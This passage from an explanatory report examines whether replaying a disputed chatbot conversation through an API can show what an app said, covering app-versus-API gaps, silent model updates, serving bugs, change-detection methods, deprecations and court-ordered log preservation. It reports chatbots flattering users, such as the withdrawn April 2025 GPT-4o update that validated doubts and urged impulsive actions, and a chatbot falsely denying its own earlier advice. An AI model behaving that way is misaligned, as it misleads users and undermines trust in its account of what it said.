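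With GPT-5.4, several of these differences reversed. Requests for more information appeared in 77 percent of API answers and 52 percent of app answers. API answers now had more headings and lists than app answers and were easier to read. Statements that the model "can't" or "cannot" do something appeared in 42 percent of API answers and 25 percent of app answers, but had been uncommon in both with GPT-5.3.

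GPT-5.4's answers in the app averaged 451 words with the short preamble that ChatGPT displayed first, and 380 without it. Its API answers averaged 425 words, so the app's answers were longer only when the preamble is counted.

The app was chattier than the API with GPT-5.3, but this difference reversed with GPT-5.4, so the earlier result would have led to the wrong prediction. Pu and colleagues tested only single questions to one company's models. They also did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, but the reversals are too large and consistent for the lack of adjustment to matter much.

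### Sources, flattery and moderation elsewhere

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) also found that ChatGPT's web interface and the API differed in their choice of news sources. Compared with a standard request, a request for more varied sources produced 1.4 times as many sites through the API and 1.9 times as many in the web interface, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Source diversity also changed from week to week, which makes a later replay harder to interpret.

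*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) broadly supports Wang and colleagues' findings on flattery. Three of the four models tested were more sycophantic in the app. DeepSeek was the exception on moral sycophancy, with a rate of 82.3 percent through the API and 43.0 percent in the app. That 39-point difference is larger than any in Wang and colleagues' tests and in the opposite direction from most of them. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the apps for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated sensitive prompts, such as hate speech, more strictly than the APIs did.

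An app can moderate more strictly than its API and also flatter users more. For example, it can refuse a dangerous request and still side with a user in a quarrel. So it makes little sense to call an app "safer" or "less safe" than its API without naming the behaviour. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about accuracy scores, which can miss differences in consistency, phrasing, sources and safety mechanisms.

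### Why the sceptic can't apply a correction

The evidence does not provide a fixed correction for converting API replay results into what the app would have produced. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, for example, found gaps between app and API answers in both directions, even though it tested only one pseudo-scientific claim.

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), higher scores mean the model gave the claim more support. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same on both in November 2025, but in another round its API scores stayed at 75 while its web scores fell to zero.

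Rankings don't transfer reliably between the API and the app either. Wang and colleagues ranked their seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by app score. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. It ranged from 0.07 on school mathematics, where all the systems scored close together, to 0.96 on a test of expert knowledge, where their scores were far apart. Rankings tend to hold when the differences between models are large, but often change when they are small.

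Of the tenant's two disputed replies, a careful API replay is likely to represent the advice at turn 4 better than the denial at turn 30. The advice is a matter of substance, like the treatments and referrals in the health answers. If the sceptic sends the right history to the right model and samples it repeatedly, its suggestions will probably be close to the app's, apart from any effect of memory or search. The denial depends more on how the chatbot responds to a challenge, which is closer to sycophancy, where the gaps have reached 28 and 39 points.

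The direction of the error is also hard to predict, because it may depend on how the tenant words her message. Suppose the app is more sycophantic than the API. If she writes "You told me to withhold rent", the app will probably acknowledge the advice, and the API would deny it more often. If she writes "You never mentioned rent, did you?", the app would be more likely than the API to deny it. No study has tested this, so it remains a guess.

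The sceptic could measure the difference for this conversation by running it many times in both places, but that would take an impractical number of messages. Suppose the API denies the advice in 2 percent of replies and the app in 10 percent. The sceptic would need roughly 135 conversations on each side for a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Retyping all thirty messages each time would mean sending 4,050 messages in the app. That would take 81 hours at 150 queries every three hours, the limit Wang and colleagues set for their own software. A shared link that ends just before the disputed question would reduce the work to one message per attempt, but the tenant would have needed to create it before she knew there would be a dispute.

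## Model changes behind an unchanged name

Weeks or months may pass between the tenant's conversation and the sceptic's replay, and in that time the provider may change the model without changing its name.

### What a dated snapshot fixes

An alias is the most obvious risk, because the provider can point it to a new snapshot at any time. OpenAI released the alias chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and moved it to new snapshots on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August, according to its *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of API changes. The longest gap was 43 days, so any replay delayed by more than 43 days in that period would have reached a different snapshot. Another alias, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, moved only 13 days after its release. The *Changelog* dates each move but doesn't describe how the new snapshot behaves.

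A sceptic who asks for a dated snapshot avoids this problem, but other things can still change.

| What can change | Does a dated snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The snapshot behind an alias | Yes, because the request doesn't use the alias |
| The model's weights | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Numerical precision | Not necessarily, since the provider can run the same model with fewer digits |
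| Serving software and hardware | No |
| The system prompt | No, although an API caller can write their own and keep it the same |
| Routing rules and filters | No |

OpenAI's changelog records changes to models whose names stayed the same. On 3 February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for API customers by optimising its serving software, and stated that the weights were unchanged. Faster software may add numbers in a different order, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. On 13 March OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images, eight days after the model's release. If the tenant had uploaded a photo of the boiler on 10 March, the model could have interpreted it differently in a replay on 20 March, under the same name.

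System prompts can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. Even with a dated snapshot of the model, anyone trying to reproduce Grok's replies from those days would also have needed the altered prompt.

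### The same alias in August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues found that a chatbot's behaviour had reversed within two months while its alias stayed the same. Samuel Paech had run the SpiralBench benchmark through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues sent 14 of Paech's 30 opening messages to the same aliases and compared the resulting conversations with the ones he had obtained from those messages. GPT-5 graded both sets.

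In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour (such as flattery and reinforcing delusions) as positive behaviour (such as pushing back). In October, this ratio was roughly reversed. Human graders' scores for October give a ratio of only 2.6 to 1 in favour of positive behaviour, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Different people ran the two tests, so a difference in procedure could have affected the results. A large difference is less likely because Paech later joined the project and the researchers reused much of his code. Better evidence against a procedural effect is that chatgpt-4o-latest behaved about the same in both months. If the October procedure had made conversations calmer, its conversations should have become calmer too.

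GPT-4o is an imperfect control because its October behaviour was so overwhelmingly negative that a modest effect of procedure might have gone unnoticed. A setting may also have affected only GPT-5. But a change behind the alias explains the complete reversal much more easily than either possibility.

OpenAI described gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot then in use in ChatGPT, so the natural guess is that the snapshot changed. Kirgis and colleagues list other possible differences behind a shared name, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), system prompts, tools, safety filters and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits). The comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

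Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" when behaviour can change this much while the version stays the same. That conclusion goes too far, because an alias is not a version, and they did not test a dated snapshot in both months. Their result is still a serious problem for replay through an alias. If a user had published a delusional conversation from August, a sceptic replaying it in October could have seen the model push back and wrongly concluded that the user had invented it.

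*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported large shifts between two explicitly different versions of ChatGPT's models, although critics objected that changes in formatting explained part of the result.

### GPT-4o in the last week of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update within a week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) gives the dates. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

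According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that the rollback to the old version was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day.

| Date in 2025 | What a ChatGPT user could get under the name GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | The earlier version or the update |
| 26 April to late on 27 April | The update |
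| Late on 27 April to the start of the rollback on 28 April | The update with a revised system prompt |
| During the rollback, 28–29 April | The update or the earlier version |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

If the tenant's conversation had taken place on Saturday 26 April, a sceptic who retyped it into ChatGPT on Wednesday 30 April would have tested a different model, although both would have seen the name GPT-4o. On the morning of 29 April, two users could also have had different versions at the same time, depending on whether they paid.

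One of the clearest silent changes was a GPT-4o update that OpenAI expected to have subtle effects and did not announce in advance. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. VentureBeat (2025) dates that statement to 29 April. The fuller account three days later said OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

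OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. So a sceptic who gets the usual scores on a few standard questions has poor evidence that the model still behaves as it did. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse. A bare API request leaves out that memory, so a replay would not reproduce this effect even with the right snapshot.

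### When the servers go wrong

Claude's answers worsened for some users in August and September 2025, even though Anthropic had not intended to change any model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in how the company served its models.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased this share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

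The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the user's next messages would probably go there too. If each message had independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, about 21 percent of thirty-turn conversations would have included at least one misrouted message (1 − 0.992^30). Stickiness would concentrate the misrouted messages in fewer conversations. One user could therefore have had a consistently poor conversation while almost everyone who tried to reproduce it got normal answers.

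A sceptic using Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI would have been much less likely to encounter the fault than one using Anthropic's own API. The misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced an error on some of its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Such a reply looks like a crude forgery, and a replay after Anthropic withdrew the change on 2 September would almost certainly not have reproduced it.

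The remaining fault came from an attempt to fix a rounding problem. Some of the software calculated token probabilities in 16 bits and some in 32, so different parts could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in late August 2025 because engineers believed they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes.

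This kind of fault could turn an acknowledgement into a denial. In the earlier two-token example, "did" is the more likely token. If the server drops it, only "never" remains, and the reply denies the advice at any temperature. Nobody has reported a denial with this cause, but the example shows how a genuine reply can contradict the one to which the model assigned a higher probability.

Anthropic confirmed the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but they withdrew the code from that model as a precaution. Outsiders lack the engineers' access to the company's servers, so their failure to reproduce a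 strange reply is even weaker evidence that it never occurred.

Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults don't contradict that, since none was a deliberate attempt to save computing resources. But the company had received complaints since early August and at first could not tell them apart from ordinary variation in user feedback. Its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), did not report fixes for every known cause until 12 September, more than five weeks after the misrouting began. The sceptic should therefore check a provider's status page again some weeks after the disputed conversation.

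### Changes in the app alone

An app can change while its API stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes a month of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, then reversed this on 7 April. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. In a later test, a system prompt change lowered scores by 3 percent, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

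The change most relevant to a disputed denial came on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in its context. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. The model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it "forgetful and repetitive" until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

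A chatbot app with the same bug could lose the reasoning behind the rent advice if the tenant went out for two hours before turn 30. This could explain why the chatbot misstated its reasons, but the bug alone would not explain a flat denial, because the visible recommendation would still be in the context. The sceptic would have no reason to suspect that the reasoning was missing, especially after confirming that the API had not changed.

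Saved records can help expose such changes. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ (2026). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults it describes. The session files showed her how the product's behaviour had changed over time, which she could not have learned by testing it after the complaints began.

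### How outsiders detect a change

Detection methods collect outputs at two times and test whether they differ by more than normal variation. An early example is *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). As Chauvin and colleagues describe it, the method collects replies of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts and counts the positions where pairs of replies have different tokens. Its statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, is large when replies from different times are less alike than replies from the same time.

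This works with any API that returns text, but it is expensive to repeat often. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint (a model as offered by a particular provider) every hour would cost about $146 a year.

#### Log-probability tracking

Log-probability tracking lowers the cost to 14 cents a year. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone. They vary slightly from request to request, so the method averages several requests from each period and calculates

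S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of different tokens, a_i is the average log probability of token i in the earlier period and b_i is its average in the later one. Suppose only "did" and "never" are possible, and their probabilities move from 73 and 27 percent to 70 and 30. Their log probabilities change by about 0.04 and 0.11, so S is about 0.07.

To find out whether 0.07 is unusual, the method pools the requests from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates S each time. If random splits rarely produce a value that large, the model or the system serving it has probably changed.

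Chauvin and colleagues tested methods for detecting model changes on five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with 58 altered versions of each. The smallest alteration they detected was one step of fine-tuning, a single weight update from one training example. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across all the alterations, log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Every method had more difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

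The researchers also checked 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged only large shifts, with S above 1.0 and far above the endpoint's usual values, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each hosting company chooses how to run such models, so their behavior can change even though users might expect it to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

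The method found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate for all providers, it would have found about six, so OpenAI's endpoints seem to have been more stable than most. But the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, and the method's high threshold would have missed smaller changes.

#### Prompts on the border between two answers

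Chauvin and colleagues could obtain log probabilities from only 23 percent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the text of the replies. The method relies on the near-ties that make replays unreliable at temperature zero. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts whose replies sometimes start with one word and sometimes with another. A tiny change in the model can make every reply start with the same one of those words.

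The reason is visible in a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p. If a model change moves the gap between their scores by a small amount δ, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one reply is approximately

p(1 − p)(δ / T)²

At an exact tie, p(1 − p) is always one quarter, so the signal grows without limit as the temperature T approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the signal from a tied prompt is more than 5,000 times as large as the signal from a prompt where the scores differ by 1.

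To find border inputs, the method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts. At each later check, it sends each prompt three more times and calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each reply's old and new frequencies. If the old replies were evenly split between two words and the new ones all used one of them, the distance would be 0.5.

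Three replies to one prompt are not enough for a firm conclusion. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, it will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five of five such prompts is about 1 in 1,000, so the method averages over prompts.

In tests on nine open models, the method scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks that scored about 0.9 across all alterations would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while Model Equality Testing cost $67 to reach 0.88. The method works best at temperature zero, a setting that some recent Claude models no longer support.

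Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 inexpensive live endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A sceptic who missed the notice could have copied the exact version number from the tenant's record and still tested the wrong model.

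### What monitoring can settle in a dispute

These methods need a baseline from before the disputed conversation. If the sceptic starts monitoring on the day the tenant publishes her screenshot, the monitoring can detect later changes but not changes between turn 30 and that day. Someone else may already have been monitoring the same endpoint. If their record is continuous and shows no large shift between the conversation and the replay, a change to the API model becomes a less likely explanation for a mismatch.

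Even with a good baseline, monitoring is much better at detecting a change that affects every request than one that affects only a few. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8 percent of requests, 24 hourly checks would have had an 82 percent chance of missing the fault entirely (0.992^24). If one check had been misrouted, it would have had little effect on the day's average.

A detected change may also be unrelated to the dispute. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A shift in the first word after "x" doesn't show whether the model became more likely to deny its earlier advice. To find that out, the sceptic would need saved replays of a similar conversation from before and after the shift.

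A change in the API also does not establish that the app changed. The provider may update them on different days or send their requests to different servers. An alias that is supposed to follow the app, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, makes a shared change more plausible, but the sceptic's only evidence that it follows the app is the provider's description. For the tenant's case, the most useful baseline would be a set of conversations saved from the same app in the same week, including a few in which a user asked the chatbot about its own earlier advice.

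## Withdrawn models and what only the provider can rerun

The sceptic can't replay anything on a withdrawn model, even with saved conversations from the right week. Providers withdraw models every few months, often on different dates in the app and the API.

### From notice to shutdown

OpenAI sorts its API models into three stages. An active model has no announced retirement. A deprecated model has a shutdown date but works until then. After shutdown, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. A sceptic who finds the tenant's model listed as deprecated may therefore still have months to run the replay.

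OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants such as the chat aliases. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 14 October 2026, the company gave only three months' notice for two GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1. Both models appear to be generally available, and OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter period in its list.

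OpenAI removes models from ChatGPT and from the API on separate schedules. Developers who have built software around a named model need time to test a replacement, whereas ChatGPT users simply get a different model in the menu. In November 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the date did not apply to ChatGPT, where the company had not scheduled a removal. OpenAI then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days before it removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API.

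The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a newer version of that list, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | Where | What happened or is due |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT | GPT-4o retired, except in business and education customers' custom GPTs (until 3 April) |
| 17 February 2026 | API | Shutdown of chatgpt-4o-latest |
| 11 March 2026 | ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 retired |
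| 8 May 2026 | API | Notice for gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, with shutdown set for 10 August |
| 23 July 2026 | API | Shutdown of gpt-5-chat-latest and gpt-5.1-chat-latest |
| 23 October 2026 | API | Shutdown date for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, GPT-4 and o1 |
| 11 December 2026 | API | Shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3 |
| 14 January 2027 | API | Shutdown date for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
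| 1 April 2027 | API | Shutdown date for gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 |

The dated snapshot of GPT-5.1 will outlast the ChatGPT version by more than a year. The aliases, which were meant to match the app more closely, disappeared much sooner than the snapshot will, so nobody can now repeat Kirgis and colleagues' tests of gpt-5-chat-latest under that name.

The tenant can still read an old GPT-4o conversation in ChatGPT, but OpenAI now assigns such conversations to newer models by default. If she reopens the chat and asks about the rent again, a newer model's answer will appear below GPT-4o's old replies. She will in effect be running a fixed-history replay on a different model, perhaps without realising it.

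Published shutdown dates are not always exact. VentureBeat gave 16 February as the shutdown date for chatgpt-4o-latest, a day earlier than OpenAI's list. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant noted that codex-mini-latest was still working four days after the shutdown date they had recorded. OpenAI also listed a speech model as shut down in July 2026, but later gave it a shutdown date in January 2027. The sceptic should query the API, which can return a list of available models and any shutdown dates.

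Anthropic's retired models normally reject all requests, but Claude Opus 3 is an exception. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to developers on request. Someone investigating a disputed Opus 3 conversation could therefore still test the original model. Anthropic has not promised to keep other retired models available, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

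### A conversation from 26 April 2025

Suppose the tenant's conversation took place in ChatGPT on 26 April 2025, during the few days when GPT-4o ran with an update that made it flatter users, which OpenAI then withdrew. The sceptic tries to replay the conversation in November 2026 and looks for the nearest public snapshot.

| Snapshot | Distance from the update of 24–25 April 2025 | Availability on 10 November 2026 |
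|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 11 months before | Past its shutdown date |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 8 months before | Deprecated, still answering |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 5 months before | Deprecated, still answering |
| gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11 | 6 weeks before | Shut down |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 10 days before, but a different model | Deprecated, still answering |
| gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2025-06-03 | 6 weeks after | Shut down |

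None of these is the model that answered the tenant. The general text snapshots of GPT-4o all date from 2024. The two GPT-4o variants from 2025 were built for web search and live speech, so they would be doubtful substitutes even if they were still available. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest might have pointed to the updated model for a few days, but OpenAI's deprecation lists don't record which versions it pointed to, and it no longer works.

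The best remaining choice is gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The sceptic has to request it by its full name because the plain alias gpt-4o points to the August 2024 snapshot, according to a list in the *Deprecation notice* thread. That snapshot is another three months further from the tenant's model, and the alias doesn't show which snapshot it points to.

If the sceptic supplies the first 29 turns and the disputed question, and the November snapshot denies the advice in 10 of 50 replies, the April update isn't needed to explain the denial, because an earlier GPT-4o already behaved this way with the same history. If the snapshot never denies the advice, the result is little evidence of how the model behaved on 26 April. OpenAI withdrew the April update because it agreed with users too readily, and that fault could have produced the denial if the tenant's question invited one.

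Running both surviving snapshots gives a rough idea of how much behaviour varies between versions. If the August snapshot denies the advice in 2 of 50 replies and the November one in 14, the rate was already changing, and it would be reckless to apply either figure to April. Similar rates would be better grounds for an estimate, but both snapshots predate the training change that caused the problem.

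A better check uses other people's conversations from the same weekend. Suppose the sceptic finds 40 undisputed conversations in which a user asked about earlier advice, and ChatGPT wrongly denied giving it in 12. The sceptic replays each one on the November snapshot. If the snapshot denies the advice in only 4, it probably understates how often the April model did this, and the sceptic should not take the snapshot's answer to the tenant at face value. But the conversations would have to come from a source that didn't select them for being strange, and very few people keep dated copies of ordinary chats.

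### Choosing a stand-in

A sibling snapshot, such as the November GPT-4o, shares a name and probably much of its training with the missing model. This makes it the natural choice for testing whether this kind of model could have given the rent advice at all. But a sibling's denial may reflect the disputed history it was given more than its similarity to the missing model. When Nicholls and colleagues gave GPT-4o another model's delusional conversation, it largely adopted the manner of the earlier replies.

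Sibling models don't last long either. Most outsiders also can't make a closer copy by training one on saved April conversations, because OpenAI has closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that hadn't used it before 7 May 2026. Existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

A successor model is easier to reach, but there is no single successor. In November 2025 OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest, then shut down that replacement eight months later. It has recommended gpt-5.6-sol for one GPT-4o snapshot and gpt-6-luna for the other two, while old chats in the app moved to GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4. These recommendations are meant to help developers keep their software running, and OpenAI tells developers to compare the two models' outputs before switching.

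The successor is also the substitute most likely to have lost the disputed behavior, because companies train new models partly to correct old faults. GPT-5.2 rejected the earlier model's replies when it continued the conversation that Nicholls and colleagues had recorded with GPT-5.0. Testing a successor can show whether the tenant would get the same denial today, which is a different question from the one in dispute.

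An open-weight model, by contrast, can be copied and kept, so the sceptic can fix the software, random seed and arithmetic, and someone else can repeat the test years later. Unless the tenant's chatbot ran on that model, the model's answers can't show what the chatbot tended to do, but they can show how the conversation history affects other models. If five unrelated open models all begin to deny the advice after turn 14, that turn probably has a strong effect on language models in general, including the withdrawn one.

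A hosting company can change the open models it serves, so the sceptic has to keep the model files and run them on their own machine or a rented one.

For the April conversation, it makes sense to start with the November sibling while it is still available, then use open models to test the turns that seem to matter.

### What the provider may still hold

The provider may be able to run the original model after everyone else has lost access. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's deprecation lists give the dates when access ends but not what happens to the weights. OpenAI does say there that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so it must keep at least some models for a while.

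To recreate turn 30, the provider would need, besides the weights, the full request as the model received it, with everything the app had added, and the routing record and sampling settings for each reply. People outside a company mostly don't know how much of this it keeps for an ordinary chat, or for how long.

The New York Times and other news organisations have sued OpenAI over copyright. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI keeps its output logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. They accuse it of compressing tens of billions of consumer conversations and destroying nearly all its API logs. OpenAI has told them that it does not control its enterprise customers' logs, so someone disputing a conversation with a workplace chatbot may have to ask the employer for the logs first.

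Finding one conversation in the compressed archive may be hard. In August 2025 an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, declared that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual records from the main offline store. The plaintiffs say his declarations were false. OpenAI denies that it misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material or violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

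### What courts have ordered

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats and API outputs, which were previously retained for 30 days. If the tenant had deleted her chat on 26 April, the 30 days would have run until 26 May, so the order should have covered it. The record may not have survived, however, since the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs.

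Preservation doesn't give the tenant access. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised conversations to the plaintiffs, but these date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A chat from April 2025 falls outside the sample. Even a chat from the sampled period was unlikely to be selected. If ChatGPT had produced 20 billion conversations in those two years, the chance would have been one in a thousand.

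OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would force "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" a federal district court had ever required. It had also wanted to search the sample itself and produce conversations it found. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

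The 20 million logs show that a disclosed record can still be useless for replay. OpenAI first delivered them with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation, and the judge called the data unusable. Replaying a log that heavily redacted would give the model gaps where the tenant had written names, dates or perhaps the word "rent". OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026. According to the plaintiffs, it also had to replace about 5 percent of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals.

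These orders were made in a copyright case about millions of conversations. Someone with a stake in a single chat may have more trouble. Fortune (2025) reports on a wrongful-death lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son had come to see her as a threat while using ChatGPT. According to the suit, OpenAI declined to give her estate the full history of his chats. Futurism reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT while nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on the model.

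### If the provider runs the test

A provider with the weights and the complete request could still fail to reproduce the tenant's reply word for word. It would also need the random numbers used to sample the original reply and the same serving software, hardware and batch size, details that few companies would have a reason to record for a routine conversation.

The provider can do better by scoring the recorded reply instead of generating a new one. It feeds the original context and the tenant's text into the archived model and calculates the probability of each recorded token. Small rounding differences barely affect this test. If a 300-token reply has a geometric mean probability of 0.8 per token under the archived model and 0.7 under a sibling model, the whole reply is about 2.5 × 10^17 times as probable under the archived model ((0.8/0.7)^300).

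A forged word could still go unnoticed in the total, so the provider should also check the probability of each token. If the model gave "never" a 27 percent chance at the disputed point, the denial is unremarkable. A chance of one in a million would suggest that someone changed the word or that the provider has left something out of the context. Outsiders can run the same check on an open-weight model, but commercial APIs usually report probabilities only for tokens they generate, if at all.

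An outside expert should check any such result, because the company has an interest in the answer and can make honest mistakes. OpenAI's replays of its own conversations underestimated one kind of misbehaviour about 21-fold, apparently because of the replay software. In the copyright case, the parties disagree about whether OpenAI was able to search its logs, and much of the testimony on that point is blacked out in the public version of the plaintiffs' motion.

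Observing a rerun on site may not be enough. The expert would also need an independent copy of the inputs, settings and results. Earlier in the case, the plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's training data in a controlled environment in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines.

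The expert could also test the method on conversations whose history is known. Suppose ten users each supply one genuine chat from the same week, and the expert alters one reply in five of them. The provider's staff must then use the archived model to identify the five altered chats without access to the logs. A random guess would have a 1 in 252 chance of being right. If the staff succeed, their finding about the tenant's chat deserves more trust.

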